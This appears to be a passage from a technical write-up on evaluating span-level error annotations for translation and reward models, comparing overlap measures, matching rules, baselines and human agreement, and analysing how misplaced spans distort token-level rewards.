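$$\text{SoftP} = 1 - \frac{\lVert v_p - v_r \rVert_1}{L + \lVert v_p \rVert_1} \qquad \text{SoftR} = 1 - \frac{\lVert v_p - v_r \rVert_1}{L + \lVert v_r \rVert_1}$$

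and SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The following scores apply the formula to the poor label in a 40-token answer, with tokens instead of characters and a weight of 1 for each poor token.

| Reference poor tokens | Predicted poor tokens | F1 | SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 stray token | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| none | 20 wrong tokens | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 11–18 and 36–38 | none | 0.00 | 0.75 |
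| 11–18 and 36–38 | 14–23 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The first two rows show the improvement. To test it on real data, Lyu and colleagues added up to six false errors, one at a time, to each human annotation of a translation. When the human annotation was empty, SoftF1 fell with every added error, but F1 fell with only 17.3% of them. That low figure follows almost directly from the test's design. The first false error takes F1 from 1 to 0, and the next five cannot lower it further, so F1 falls with about one error in six. When the human annotation contained errors, both measures fell every time.

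In the last two rows, marking nothing gets a SoftF1 of 0.75, and finding five of the eleven poor tokens raises this only to 0.78. Because SoftF1 includes the length of the text in its denominator, neutral text distorts it as it does accuracy. The published SoftF1 scores are also close together, at 0.89 and 0.92 for systems with F1 scores of 0.30 and 0.53. With Llama-3.3-70B and 256 candidates, selecting annotations by SoftF1 instead of taking the most probable one raised SoftF1 from 0.919 to 0.932 but lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.513. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation favours the method that optimises the same measure.

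SoftF1 is therefore useful for choosing between candidate annotations, but it is not a good main score for a reward model. A simpler way to handle answers with no poor spans in the reference is to report, alongside pooled F1, how often the model marks a poor span in them and how many tokens it marks. This distinguishes one stray token from a 20-token span, and the score for the remaining answers keeps its usual meaning.

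Lyu and colleagues also note that none of these overlap measures, including their own, scores boundary quality separately. In the 40-token example, every score for the poor label would be the same if the model had split its single poor span at 14–23 into ten one-token spans.

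## Scoring whole spans: exact, partial and threshold matches

Splitting a predicted ten-token span into ten one-token spans doesn't change the token scores, but someone who reads the marks as a list of faults sees ten faults instead of one.

Counting whole spans also keeps long spans from dominating the score. The reference in the 40-token example has one poor span of eight tokens and another of three. Finding only the longer span gives a token recall of 0.73, and finding only the shorter one gives 0.27, although in both cases the model has found one of the two faults. Short spans can contain serious faults, such as a wrong date.

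### Pairing the spans

Comparing the number of predicted spans with the number of reference spans isn't enough, because equal numbers could refer to different faults. *In the Blind* (2026) tested xCOMET, a neural network trained to mark translation errors, on seven language pairs. The correlation between its span counts and the human counts ranged from −0.08 to 0.43.

An evaluator therefore has to pair predicted spans with reference spans that have the same label. The evaluator then decides which pairs overlap well enough to count, and selects pairs so that no span appears twice. This is one-to-one matching, also known as bipartite matching. With $m$ selected pairs, $n_p$ predicted spans and $n_r$ reference spans, the scores are

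$$\text{precision} = \frac{m}{n_p} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m}{n_r} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_p + n_r}$$

How predicted spans are paired with reference spans can affect the score. Suppose the reference spans are 1–4 and 6–10, the predicted spans are 4–8 and 10–12, and any overlap counts as a match. A greedy program starts with the largest overlap, which pairs 4–8 with 6–10. The remaining spans, 1–4 and 10–12, don't overlap, so the program finds only one pair and the F1 is 0.50. An optimal program pairs 4–8 with 1–4 and 10–12 with 6–10, for an F1 of 1.00. WMT plans to use optimal matching this year, and greedy matching only if optimal matching takes too much computation.

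### Which pairs count

In the 40-token example, the only poor spans that overlap are the reference span at 11–18 and the predicted span at 14–23. They share five tokens and together cover 13. No predicted span overlaps the other reference span, at 36–38, so recall cannot exceed 0.50 under any matching rule.

**Exact match** requires two spans to have the same start and end. The example pair doesn't, so F1 is 0. Perrella and colleagues think this may be too strict for translation errors, because human annotators often disagree on boundaries too.

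Under **any overlap**, two spans match if they share at least one token or character. The example pair matches, so precision is 1.00, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. *Beyond Prompts* uses this rule with one-to-one matching for its main score because it mainly tests whether an evaluator finds the error at all.

A threshold is a compromise between these two rules. The evaluator calculates the overlap of each pair and accepts the pair if the result is high enough. Two common measures, for a predicted span $p$ and a reference span $r$, are

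$$\text{IoU}(p,r) = \frac{|p \cap r|}{|p \cup r|} \qquad \text{OC}(p,r) = \frac{|p \cap r|}{\min(|p|,|r|)}$$

This section applies **IoU** to a single pair of spans, whereas the previous section applied it to all marked tokens at once. The example pair has an IoU of 5/13, or 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the pair does not count as a match, so F1 is 0.

If the predicted spans don't overlap each other and neither do the reference spans, a threshold strictly above 0.5 automatically makes the matching one-to-one. To match a predicted span, a reference span has to contain more than half of the predicted span's tokens, and two non-overlapping reference spans cannot both do that.

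An IoU threshold is stricter for short spans. Text2Grad's poor spans in summaries have a median length of six tokens. If a span of that length shifts by two tokens, its IoU is 4/8, or 0.50, and if it shifts by three, its IoU is 0.33. A 30-token span has to shift by ten tokens for its IoU to fall to 0.50.

**The overlap coefficient (OC)** divides the overlap by the length of the shorter span. The example pair has an OC of 5/8, or 0.63, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 (F1 0.67) but not 0.8 (F1 0). *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* uses 0.8, with greedy one-to-one matching on characters. In one of its examples, a person marked the German for "take a hot toe separator and apply it to your face", a span of 60 characters. The other annotation covers 40 characters, including one extra word at the start but leaving out "apply to your face" at the end. The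 two share 34 characters, so the OC is 34/40, or 0.85, and the pair counts as a full match.

**A token tolerance** limits the boundary error directly. The same paper tested language models on translations with one known error each. It first required exact boundaries, then also accepted predictions that contained the whole reference span and up to three extra tokens on either side. With the paper's improved prompt, F1 for errors of meaning rose as follows.

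| Model | Exact boundaries | Up to three extra tokens per side |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

This shows that many of the misses were in the right place but too long. But allowing three extra tokens per side is generous for a short span, since a seven-token prediction would count as correct for a one-token error. The example pair still fails because the prediction leaves out the first three tokens of the reference span.

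### Credit in proportion to overlap

All of these rules give a pair either full credit or none. Perrella and colleagues recommend "match with partial overlap and partial credit" (MPP), which accepts any overlapping pair but gives it credit in proportion to the overlap. For a set $M$ of one-to-one pairs,

$$P_{\text{MPP}} = \frac{1}{n_p} \sum_{(p,r) \in M} \frac{|p \cap r|}{|p|} \qquad R_{\text{MPP}} = \frac{1}{n_r} \sum_{(p,r) \in M} \frac{|p \cap r|}{|r|}$$

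The program chooses the pairs that give the highest F1. Unpaired spans add nothing to the sums but still count in $n_p$ or $n_r$. Every span has equal weight, whatever its length. Perrella and colleagues count characters, but tokens work the same way.

In the example, half of the predicted span is right, so precision is 5/10, or 0.50. The prediction covers 5/8 of one reference span and none of the other, so recall is (0.625 + 0) / 2, or 0.31. F1 is 0.38. (It equals the pair's IoU only by coincidence.)

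For a whole test set, Perrella and colleagues average over all spans instead of scoring each translation first. WMT's version also weights spans by severity, giving 1 to a major error and 0.25 to a minor one, so a falsely marked minor error lowers the score less than a falsely marked major one.

### How the rule changes the ranking

Perrella and colleagues also ranked their 13 translation-error systems under several of these rules, using pooled results. Five of the systems show how much a system's rank depends on the rule.

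| System | Exact match | Any overlap | MPP | WMT 2025 character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIP.sec | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| AutoLQA41 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 |

AIP.sec, a competition entry, ranks first under one rule and second to last under another. Under MPP it has the highest precision of all 13 systems (37.3%) but a recall of only 12.0%. It seems to mark few errors but to place their boundaries where the annotators did, which exact match rewards most. xCOMET-XXL, a large version of xCOMET, has lower precision (16.4%) but higher recall (21.4%).

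Nobody knows the true ranking of these systems, so the table alone cannot show which rule is best. Perrella and colleagues therefore tested the rules by adding more and more characters to both ends of the error spans that four language models had predicted. A sound score should fall as the spans become less precise. MPP did fall, but the any-overlap score rose, because longer spans are more likely to touch a reference span. Exact match dropped almost to zero after a few extra characters, so it could no longer distinguish a slightly long span from a very long one.

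The matching rule can also affect whether a model appears to beat a person. *Beyond Prompts* compared language models with a professional translator on English–Russian translations, using two other professionals' annotations as the reference. When any overlap counted as a match, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 47.3 out of 100 and the translator had 45.5. Under MPP, Claude's F1 fell to 36.8, while the translator's was about 40, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

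Claude's recall barely changed between the two rules (47.8 to 45.9), but its precision fell from 46.9 to 30.6. When Claude found an error, its span usually covered almost all of the human span, but about a third of a typical matching span lay outside the human one. Comparing the two rules in this way is an easy way to test whether a model's spans are too long, as they were here, or too short, in which case recall would fall instead.

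*Beyond Prompts* still prefers any overlap, arguing that MPP gives too little credit when a model and an expert mark the same error at different lengths. As a check, GPT-5.4 decided which annotations described the same error, regardless of boundaries. Claude scored 54.1 and the translator 53.1. However, GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test and may share their habits. Preferring any overlap is reasonable when a person will read the marks, but MPP is more relevant for a reward model, because training also acts on any extra words the model marks.

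### Predictions that exploit a rule

When developers choose prompts or settings by their score, a weak rule can lead them to pick ones that benefit from its flaws, even if nobody intends this. The following table applies the rules to five predictions for the poor label in the 40-token answer, using one-to-one matching and reference spans at tokens 11–18 and 36–38.

| Predicted poor spans | Exact | Any overlap | IoU ≥ 0.5 | OC ≥ 0.8 | MPP | Token F1 |
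|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–23 (the original prediction) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 1–40 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 1–20 and 21–40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| only 11 and only 36 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 11 one-token spans, one on each reference token | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Very long spans score well when any overlap counts as a match. A single span over the whole answer scores the same as the original prediction, and without one-to-one matching it would score 1.00, because it overlaps both reference spans. One-to-one matching prevents this, but a model can still score 1.00 by splitting the answer into two halves that each contain one fault.

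MPP is also higher for the two halves than for the original prediction (0.43 against 0.38), because they fully cover the fault that the original missed. Yet 29 of their 40 tokens would wrongly get −1. MPP fell when Perrella and colleagues lengthened spans across whole test sets, but excessive marking can still raise it in a single answer.

*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports that, in a competition on errors in dialectal Arabic translation, widening the predicted spans raised the competition's score by 0.0090 but the MPP score by only 0.0019. The competition's score was the average of character F1 and an F1 for error categories, so any-overlap scores aren't the only ones that can reward extra characters.

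The overlap coefficient (OC) can give tiny spans high scores. A one-token span inside a reference span has an OC of 1, because the shorter span lies completely within the longer one. A model that marks only two tokens of an eleven-token reference span therefore gets a perfect score. Spans that are much too long can also pass if they contain the whole reference span.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* gives some evidence of this effect. xCOMET-XXL marked more and shorter spans than the language models in the test. With an OC threshold, it scored higher than Mistral-Large (0.28 against 0.23), but on character F1 it scored slightly lower (0.26 against 0.28). The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for character F1 overlap.

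*Split spans* score well without one-to-one matching. In the last row, all 11 predicted spans overlap a reference span and both reference spans are covered at least in part, so counting any overlap as a match would give an F1 of 1.00. With one-to-one matching, nine of the 11 predicted spans have no partner and F1 falls to 0.31. Perrella and colleagues point out the same problem with character scores, which give a perfect F1 to a system that marks every faulty character as a separate error.

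The effect of one-to-one matching depends on the system. In one comparison from *In the Blind*, 878 of xCOMET's 4,433 spans overlapped a human span, and together they matched 859 different human spans. One-to-one matching could lower precision from 19.8% to 19.4%, or further if some predictions overlapped several human spans.

One-to-one matching can also be too severe. If a model marks the reference span 11–18 as 11–14 and 15–18, every token reward is right, but the MPP score for that span is 0.50. Evaluators who only care about the training signal can avoid this by merging neighbouring spans that share a label, in both the prediction and the reference, before scoring. They shouldn't merge spans if they want to count faults, because two neighbouring spans may describe different problems.

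An IoU threshold of 0.5 rejects every prediction in the table, but it can still accept a predicted span twice as long as the reference span. For the reference span 11–18, a prediction of 7–22 gets full credit, although half of its tokens are wrong. The threshold also gives the original prediction the same score as an empty one, so it works better alongside a measure with partial credit.

### Measuring the boundary error in tokens

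None of these scores shows which boundary is wrong or in which direction. An evaluator can measure this directly by subtracting the reference position from the predicted position at each end of a pair:

$$\text{start offset} = \text{start}_p - \text{start}_r \qquad \text{end offset} = \text{end}_p - \text{end}_r$$

| Label | Reference | Predicted | Start offset | End offset | Missing tokens | Extra tokens |
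|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 11–18 | 14–23 | +3 | +5 | 3 | 5 |
| good | 22–29 | 24–29 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A predicted span with a positive start offset starts late and misses words, and one with a positive end offset runs on into extra words. Negative offsets mean the reverse. In the toe separator example, the offsets in words are −1 at the start and −4 at the end. If two spans overlap, the absolute values of their offsets add up to the number of tokens that only one of them covers. For the poor pair, that total is eight.

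Early and late boundaries can cancel out in an average, so the mean offset can be zero even when the boundaries are wrong. The median absolute offset avoids this problem, though the signed median can still reveal a consistent tendency to start or end late. The evaluator should also report the share of boundaries that are exact or within one token, separately for starts and ends and for good and poor spans.

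If nearly every span's end is off by exactly one character, the cause is probably the program, not the model. Perrella and colleagues define a span's end as its last character, while WMT's file format uses the position after it. Comparing spans from the two conventions without converting them would shift every end by one.

Offsets can be measured only for paired spans, so they depend on the pairing rule. An IoU threshold of 0.5 would exclude the poor pair and its large offsets, so a stricter threshold would make the boundaries look better. It is safer to accept any overlap, choose the one-to-one pairs with the largest total overlap, and report how many spans on each side have no partner. Without those counts, a model that finds only one easy fault per answer could appear to have excellent boundaries.

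### Choosing a rule

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model reproduce the reference phrase exactly? | exact match | an error of one token counts as a complete miss |
| How many separate faults does it find at all? | any overlap, one-to-one | favours long spans |
| How many faults does it find with roughly the right boundaries? | IoU threshold, one-to-one | harder on short spans |
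| How often does one span lie mostly inside the other? | overlap coefficient threshold, one-to-one | accepts single tokens and very long spans |
| How well does it find and delimit faults if each counts equally? | MPP | penalises splits that leave the token rewards unchanged |
| Which boundary is wrong, and by how much? | start and end offsets in tokens | covers only spans with a partner |
| How much of the token-level marking is right? | token F1 for each label | long spans dominate, and splits have no effect |

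## Judging whether a score is low: baselines, other systems and people

In the 40-token example, the reward model has a token F1 of 0.48 for the poor label. To tell whether that is low, an evaluator needs a floor, which is the score of a marker that ignores the text, and a ceiling, which is the score of a second person who marks the same answers.

### What guesswork scores

The simplest baselines mark nothing or everything. A blank output has a pooled F1 of 0, but averaging F1 over answers gives it a misleadingly high score. Perrella and colleagues confirmed this by randomly deleting error marks that language models had made. As they deleted more marks, the average F1 rose and the pooled F1 fell.

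Marking every token as poor gives a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, the share of tokens that lie in reference poor spans. The scores are therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi} \qquad \text{IoU} = \pi$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 11/40, so marking every token as poor gives an F1 of 0.43 and an IoU of 0.28. The model's 0.48 and 0.31 are only slightly better. The F1 from marking every token rises with the share of poor tokens, from 0.10 when 5% are poor to 0.67 when half are. An F1 of 0.40 would be a good result in the first case, but in the second it would be lower than the score from marking every token.

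Whole-span scores also have a baseline, which can be surprisingly high. In the English–Russian test set of *Beyond Prompts*, an expert marked an average of about 5.35 errors per translation. If a program marks each entire translation as one error, any overlap counts as a match, and every translation contains at least one error, then precision is 1, recall is 1/5.35 and F1 is about 0.31. On the same translations, GPT-5.2 scored 0.27 with the well-known evaluation prompt GEMBA-MQM and 0.31 with another, MQM-AE. GPT-5.2's marks are far more useful than one mark over the whole translation, but an any-overlap score of 0.3 does not show this.

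Marking everything is an unfair comparison for a cautious model. If a model marked only two of the 40 tokens and both were right, its F1 would be 0.31, well below 0.43. A better baseline for such a model is a random marker that keeps the number and length of its spans and changes only their positions. An evaluator can simulate it as follows:

1. In each answer, treat every predicted span as one block and every remaining token as a separate item.
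2. Shuffle the blocks and items. Their new order gives each span a random position without overlaps.
3. Score the shuffled spans over the whole test set, with the same rules as the real predictions.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and report the mean score and the score that only 5% of the runs exceed.

The model in the example predicted one poor span of ten tokens, which has 31 possible positions in a 40-token answer (ignoring the good span for simplicity). A marker that chose among these positions at random would have a mean F1 of 0.28, compared with the model's 0.48. But nine of the 31 positions score at least 0.48, so the random marker would do at least as well as the model 29% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of skill. Over several hundred answers, the random marker's average would be close to 0.28, and a model that averaged 0.48 would clearly be better than chance.

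If a model marks text at random, its expected recall is roughly the share of the text it marks. Text2Grad's reward model found 22% of the poor tokens in UltraFeedback, which is better than chance only if it marked clearly less than 22% of the text as poor.

For exact match, spans placed at random are too easy to beat because they usually cut phrases in half. Randomly chosen noun phrases or clauses make a harder baseline. A model that beats it has learned something about which phrases are poor, not only where phrases begin and end.

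Some measures have a correction for chance built in. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also counts true negatives (TN), the tokens that neither side marks:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

MCC is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for guesswork. The model in the example has an MCC of 0.29. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports both F1 and MCC for a system that marks translation errors with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. On Chinese–English translations, the system has a word-level F1 of 0.34 and an MCC of 0.32. Together with a recall of almost 70%, these scores imply that errors covered only about 6% of the words. Marking every word would then give an F1 of about 0.12, so the system's 0.34 is a better result than the 0.48 in the example.

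### How far people agree

People who mark the same text independently also choose quite different spans. Riley and colleagues had three professional translators mark errors in each translated news article. Character F1 between translators, with half credit where the severity differed, was 0.31 to 0.32 for Chinese–English and 0.32 to 0.35 for English–German. A system that scored 0.33 against one of these translators would agree with that translator about as well as another translator did.

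Perrella and colleagues compared people and language models on four test sets with three independent annotations each. They used one annotation as the reference and scored the other two with MPP, the span measure that gives credit in proportion to overlap. People scored between 0.28 and 0.44. On the English–German set from 2022, the two human annotations scored 0.44 and 0.41, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.31. On Chinese–English, the same model scored 0.40, between the human scores of 0.398 and 0.421.

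The ceiling also depends on who the second person is and how much time they spend. *Beyond Prompts* scored four groups against the same expert references, counting any overlap as a match.

| Annotators | Typical time per translation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another professional translator | 14 minutes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| non-translators with the same instructions, seeing two translations of each text | 5 minutes | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
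| non-translators with the same instructions, seeing one translation | 5 minutes | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| WMT annotators with simpler instructions | about 1 minute | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The WMT annotators marked far fewer errors, but an expert had usually marked the places they did mark. GPT-5.2's score of 0.27 would look superhuman if their 0.21 were taken as the ceiling. The second annotator should therefore have the same training, instructions and time as the person who made the reference.

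A system can score above even a well-chosen ceiling. The best system in *Beyond Prompts*, ORBIT-MC, has three language models mark a translation and one of them merge the results. It scored 0.52, more than the experts' 0.46. Each expert overlooks some errors and marks a few that nobody else would. Merging several sets of marks probably removes some quirks of this kind, so the result can be closer to each expert than the experts are to each other.

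### Why agreement rises when people revise earlier marks

In a second round, Riley and colleagues had the translators revise existing marks. For each document, one translator revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. The researchers then compared the marks of the translator who had revised their own with those of the other two.

| Annotations compared | Chinese–English | English–German |
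|---|---|---|
| both independent | 0.31–0.32 | 0.32–0.35 |
| both revised | 0.36–0.37 | 0.38–0.39 |

Copying cannot explain this increase, because the first translator and the others never saw each other's marks. Most of it seems to come from errors that people had missed on the first reading, since two people who overlook different errors at first will agree more once both have looked again. Translators who revised a colleague's marks deleted 21–25% of them but added new ones equal to 55–59% of the original number. Even those who revised their own marks added 30–41%.

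Some of the increase may be due to chance, because people who mark more text overlap more by accident. If two people each marked a random 10% of a text, their expected F1 would be about 0.10, and at 13% it would be about 0.13. But the translators' marks also agreed more often on which of two translations was better. For English–German, this agreement rose from about 0.57 to about 0.65, which is hard to explain by extra marks in random places.

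A revised annotation would agree closely with the one it started from whether or not the original marks were right, because translators left 62–67% of a colleague's marks unchanged. Riley and colleagues tested how carefully people check by planting false error marks on random spans of one or two tokens that none of the three translators had marked. On average, revisers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One translator left 79% unchanged. Revisers would probably leave a wrong mark unchanged more often if it were plausible rather than random.

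People who start from a machine's marks add many of their own, but the machine's marks still influence the result. In a small experiment in *Beyond Prompts*, experts marked 5.6 errors per translation without ORBIT-MC's report and 7.0 after reading it. The report listed 8.1.

A reference that people made by checking a model's marks is biased towards that model and any model trained to imitate it. For example, Text2Grad's reward model was trained to imitate GPT-4o's spans, so its score would be too high if the reference were a corrected version of GPT-4o's spans. Revision is still a good way to improve a reference if the revisers see only marks from people or from a model unrelated to the one under test. The human score used as a ceiling should come from someone who started with unmarked text.

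### Scores of other systems

Published scores for translation errors range from below 0.10 to above 0.50, but much of that range comes from differences in the material and the measure.

| System | How it works | Translations | Measure | F1 | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM with GPT-5.2 (*Beyond Prompts*) | short prompt with examples | English–Russian | any overlap | 0.27 | 0.46 |
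| MQM-AE with GPT-5.2 (*Beyond Prompts*) | human guidelines as a prompt | English–Russian | any overlap | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| ORBIT-MC (*Beyond Prompts*) | merges three models' marks | English–Russian | any overlap | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Perrella and colleagues) | prompt without examples | English–German, 2023 | MPP | 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B (Xu and colleagues) | prompt with error types chosen for each text | Chinese–English, 2023 | word F1 | 0.34 | none |
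| GPT-5.2 (*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*) | prompt with examples | test questions in nine languages | character F1 | 0.48 | none |

The first three rows can be compared with each other, and each system can be compared with a person in its own row. Other comparisons are unreliable. For example, Xu and colleagues' 0.34 is slightly higher than the agreement between Riley and colleagues' translators on Chinese–English, but Xu and colleagues count words and ignore severity, while Riley and colleagues count characters and deduct for the wrong severity.

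GPT-5.2 scored 0.27 in one study and 0.48 in another, but these scores don't show on which material it came closer to human performance. The study with the higher score had only one professional per language, so it has no measure of human agreement to serve as a ceiling. It also compared the professionals' spans with the models' proposals as a final check. If that check led to changes in any spans, the reference may favour the models slightly.

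The 2025 WMT competition had a second human annotation for most language pairs. Lavie and colleagues report the following character F1 scores for four of those pairs.

| Translations | Best baseline or main entry | Second human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Human agreement is high for Arabic and Bhojpuri, probably because annotators marked whole passages rather than precise spans. Some translation systems wrote in the wrong dialect or mixed several languages, which would lead annotators to do this. A baseline that marks everything might then score very well, but the competition didn't include one. Its only baselines were two versions of xCOMET. Perrella and colleagues add that the two human annotations may sometimes come from the same person, which would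 make the human ceiling too high.

The scores of hallucination detectors, which mark content that a model has made up, are a weak guide to what a reward model should achieve. Mu-SHROOM, a SemEval-2025 competition for such detectors, scored systems by character IoU, which gives a lower number than F1 for the same overlap. It also covered only made-up content, whereas a poor span in Text2Grad can be accurate but redundant or badly worded.

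### Separating the causes of a low score

A low score can come from the model's mistakes, from disagreement over boundaries, or from a reference that includes only some of the passages that deserve a mark. For translation errors, boundaries seem to be the smaller part of the disagreement between people. The experts in *Beyond Prompts* had an F1 of 0.46 against each other when any overlap counted and about 0.40 under MPP. They lost about 0.54 because many spans had no match, and only about 0.05 more because the boundaries of matched spans differed. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.53 and 0.10 for the same reasons, so roughly half of its boundary loss matches what experts lose against each other.

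Selective marking can lower a system's score. ORBIT-SC, a single-model version of ORBIT, scored 0.49 on the English–Russian translations, which experts marked thoroughly, but 0.19 on English–Italian translations with WMT's quicker annotations. Its recall rose from 0.52 to 0.60, but its precision fell from 0.46 to 0.12. The languages differ too, but one would expect this pattern if the system kept finding errors that the annotators had left unmarked. The score of 0.19 is also less poor than it looks, because a second annotator scored only 0.23 on the same translations.

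Instructions matter just as much. GPT-5.2's score on the English–Russian translations rose from 0.27 with GEMBA-MQM to 0.46 with a different short prompt and two carefully chosen examples. Most of the gain came from recall, which rose from 0.20 to 0.42. The first score therefore understated the model's ability to find errors, because the first prompt didn't make clear what these annotators wanted marked.

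With a second independent annotation, an evaluator can separate the causes of a low score within one test set. Suppose a second person marks tokens 12–21 as poor in the 40-token example. This person's F1 against the reference is 0.67, so the model's 0.48 is 0.19 below the human ceiling. The evaluator can then review the 11 tokens on which the model and the reference disagree.

| Tokens | Reference | Second person | Model | Likely cause |
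|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | poor | unmarked | unmarked | boundary disagreement |
| 12–13 | poor | poor | unmarked | model starts too late |
| 19–21 | unmarked | poor | poor | boundary disagreement |
| 22–23 | unmarked | unmarked | poor | model ends too late |
| 36–38 | poor | unmarked | unmarked | disagreement over what to mark |

The model's labels differ from both people's on four of the 11 tokens, and these are the clearest mistakes. On the other seven, the second person's labels match the model's. Four of those seven are at the edges of a span that all three marked, and three belong to a span that only the reference contains. This match doesn't prove the model right, since the model and the second person could both have missed a real fault at 36–38. But training the model to fix all 11 tokens would partly teach it one annotator's habits.

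If GPT-4o produced the reference annotation, the second annotation should come from a person or an unrelated model, because another GPT-4o run would have the same preferences. The second annotator should get identical instructions, including any limit of two phrases per label. A further annotation without that limit would show how many of the reward model's extra spans are faults that GPT-4o left out because of the limit.

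The test also needs enough answers. With 225 translated segments, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's character F1 of 0.48 ran from 0.44 to 0.53. With 100 answers, the interval would be about 1.5 times as wide, so a gap of 0.05 between the model and a second person could easily be due to chance.

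## What misplaced boundaries do to the reward signal

When the reward model marks the wrong tokens, the policy trains on incorrect rewards. The reward model can miss a token, giving it 0 when the reference gives it +1 or −1. It can also give a nonzero reward to a token that is neutral in the reference, or reverse the sign, giving −1 to a token in a good span or +1 to a token in a poor span.

In the 40-token example, the reference has poor spans at 11–18 and 36–38 and a good span at 22–29. The reward model marks 14–23 as poor and 24–29 as good. It misses six poor tokens (11–13 and 36–38), penalizes three unmarked tokens (19–21) and penalizes two good tokens (22–23).

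### Separating spurious from wrong-sign rewards

Precision and recall do not distinguish between these last two errors. Suppose a second model marks 14–21 and 39–40 as poor and 24–29 as good. It never confuses good with poor, but its precision and recall for both labels are the same as the original model's.

| Model | Missed | Spurious | Wrong sign | Precision and recall, poor | Precision and recall, good |
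|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 1.00 and 0.75 |
| second | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 1.00 and 0.75 |

The scores match because one wrong-sign token adds the same counts as one spurious token and one missed token together.

A three-by-three table of reference labels against predicted labels keeps the errors apart. For the original model, it looks like this:

| Reference label | Predicted good | Predicted neutral | Predicted poor | Average token reward |
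|---|---|---|---|---|
| good (8 tokens) | 6 | 0 | 2 | +0.50 |
| neutral (21 tokens) | 0 | 18 | 3 | −0.14 |
| poor (11 tokens) | 0 | 6 | 5 | −0.45 |

The wrong-sign tokens are in the cells that pair good with poor. The spurious rewards are in the neutral row, and the missed tokens are in the neutral column. A perfect model would have +1, 0 and −1 in the last column. The second model also averages −0.45 on poor tokens, but it averages +0.75 on good tokens because no penalties offset its rewards there.

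### What the UltraFeedback figures leave open

On UltraFeedback's open questions, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.22 for poor tokens, measured against GPT-4o's spans. So 54% of the tokens that the reward model penalises lie outside the reference poor spans. They don't report how many of these are neutral and how many are in good spans.

Wang and colleagues put the share of neutral tokens at about 63–70%. As a rough calculation, suppose that 65% of tokens are neutral, 20% are good and 15% are poor. If the misplaced penalties fell at random on text that isn't poor, 20/85 of them, or 24%, would hit good tokens, and about 13% of all penalised tokens would have the wrong sign. The real share could be lower, since the model has learned something about the difference between good and poor, or higher if good and poor spans are often next to each other, as in the example.

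Recall is 0.43 for good tokens and about half that for poor tokens, so the reward model is less likely to criticize poor text than to praise good text. It also marks less text than GPT-4o does. The ratio of predicted to reference tokens, which equals recall divided by precision, is 0.65 for good and 0.48 for poor.

### Does precision matter more than recall?

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the gradient, while a missed token only makes the updates sparser.

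If the reward model's misses are random and equally common for good and poor tokens, they shrink the average token reward without changing the direction of the update. For example, if the model misses half of each, the average token reward is half as large everywhere. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly predicts that random errors in pass-or-fail rewards on whole answers change the speed of learning but not its direction, as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

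There is also some evidence that false rewards do more damage than false penalties. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. In one of the code-generation experiments they describe, the final score was 20.8 with a perfect checker, 16.0 with one whose errors were mostly rejections of correct programs, and 14.6 with one whose errors were mostly acceptances of wrong programs. The two faulty checkers were equally informative by the study's measure, which is the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

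However, this argument treats low precision as if it meant many wrong signs, which it doesn't necessarily. It also omits uneven recall, which can reverse the signal even when every mark is correct. Suppose the policy often ends an answer with "consult a professional", and the reference labels this phrase poor in 60 answers out of 100 and good in the other 40. Each token of the phrase should get a total reward of 40 − 60 = −20. With the UltraFeedback recalls, the reward model finds 43% of the good cases and 22% of the poor ones, so the total is 17.2 − 13.2 = +4, and the policy would learn to use the phrase more. At these recall rates, the same would happen with any phrase that is poor in 50% to 66% of its uses.

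Misses can also cluster on one type of fault. If the reward model never quotes invented numbers, for example, the policy gets no direct penalty for them however long it trains. Recall over all poor tokens wouldn't reveal this if the reward model found most other faults.

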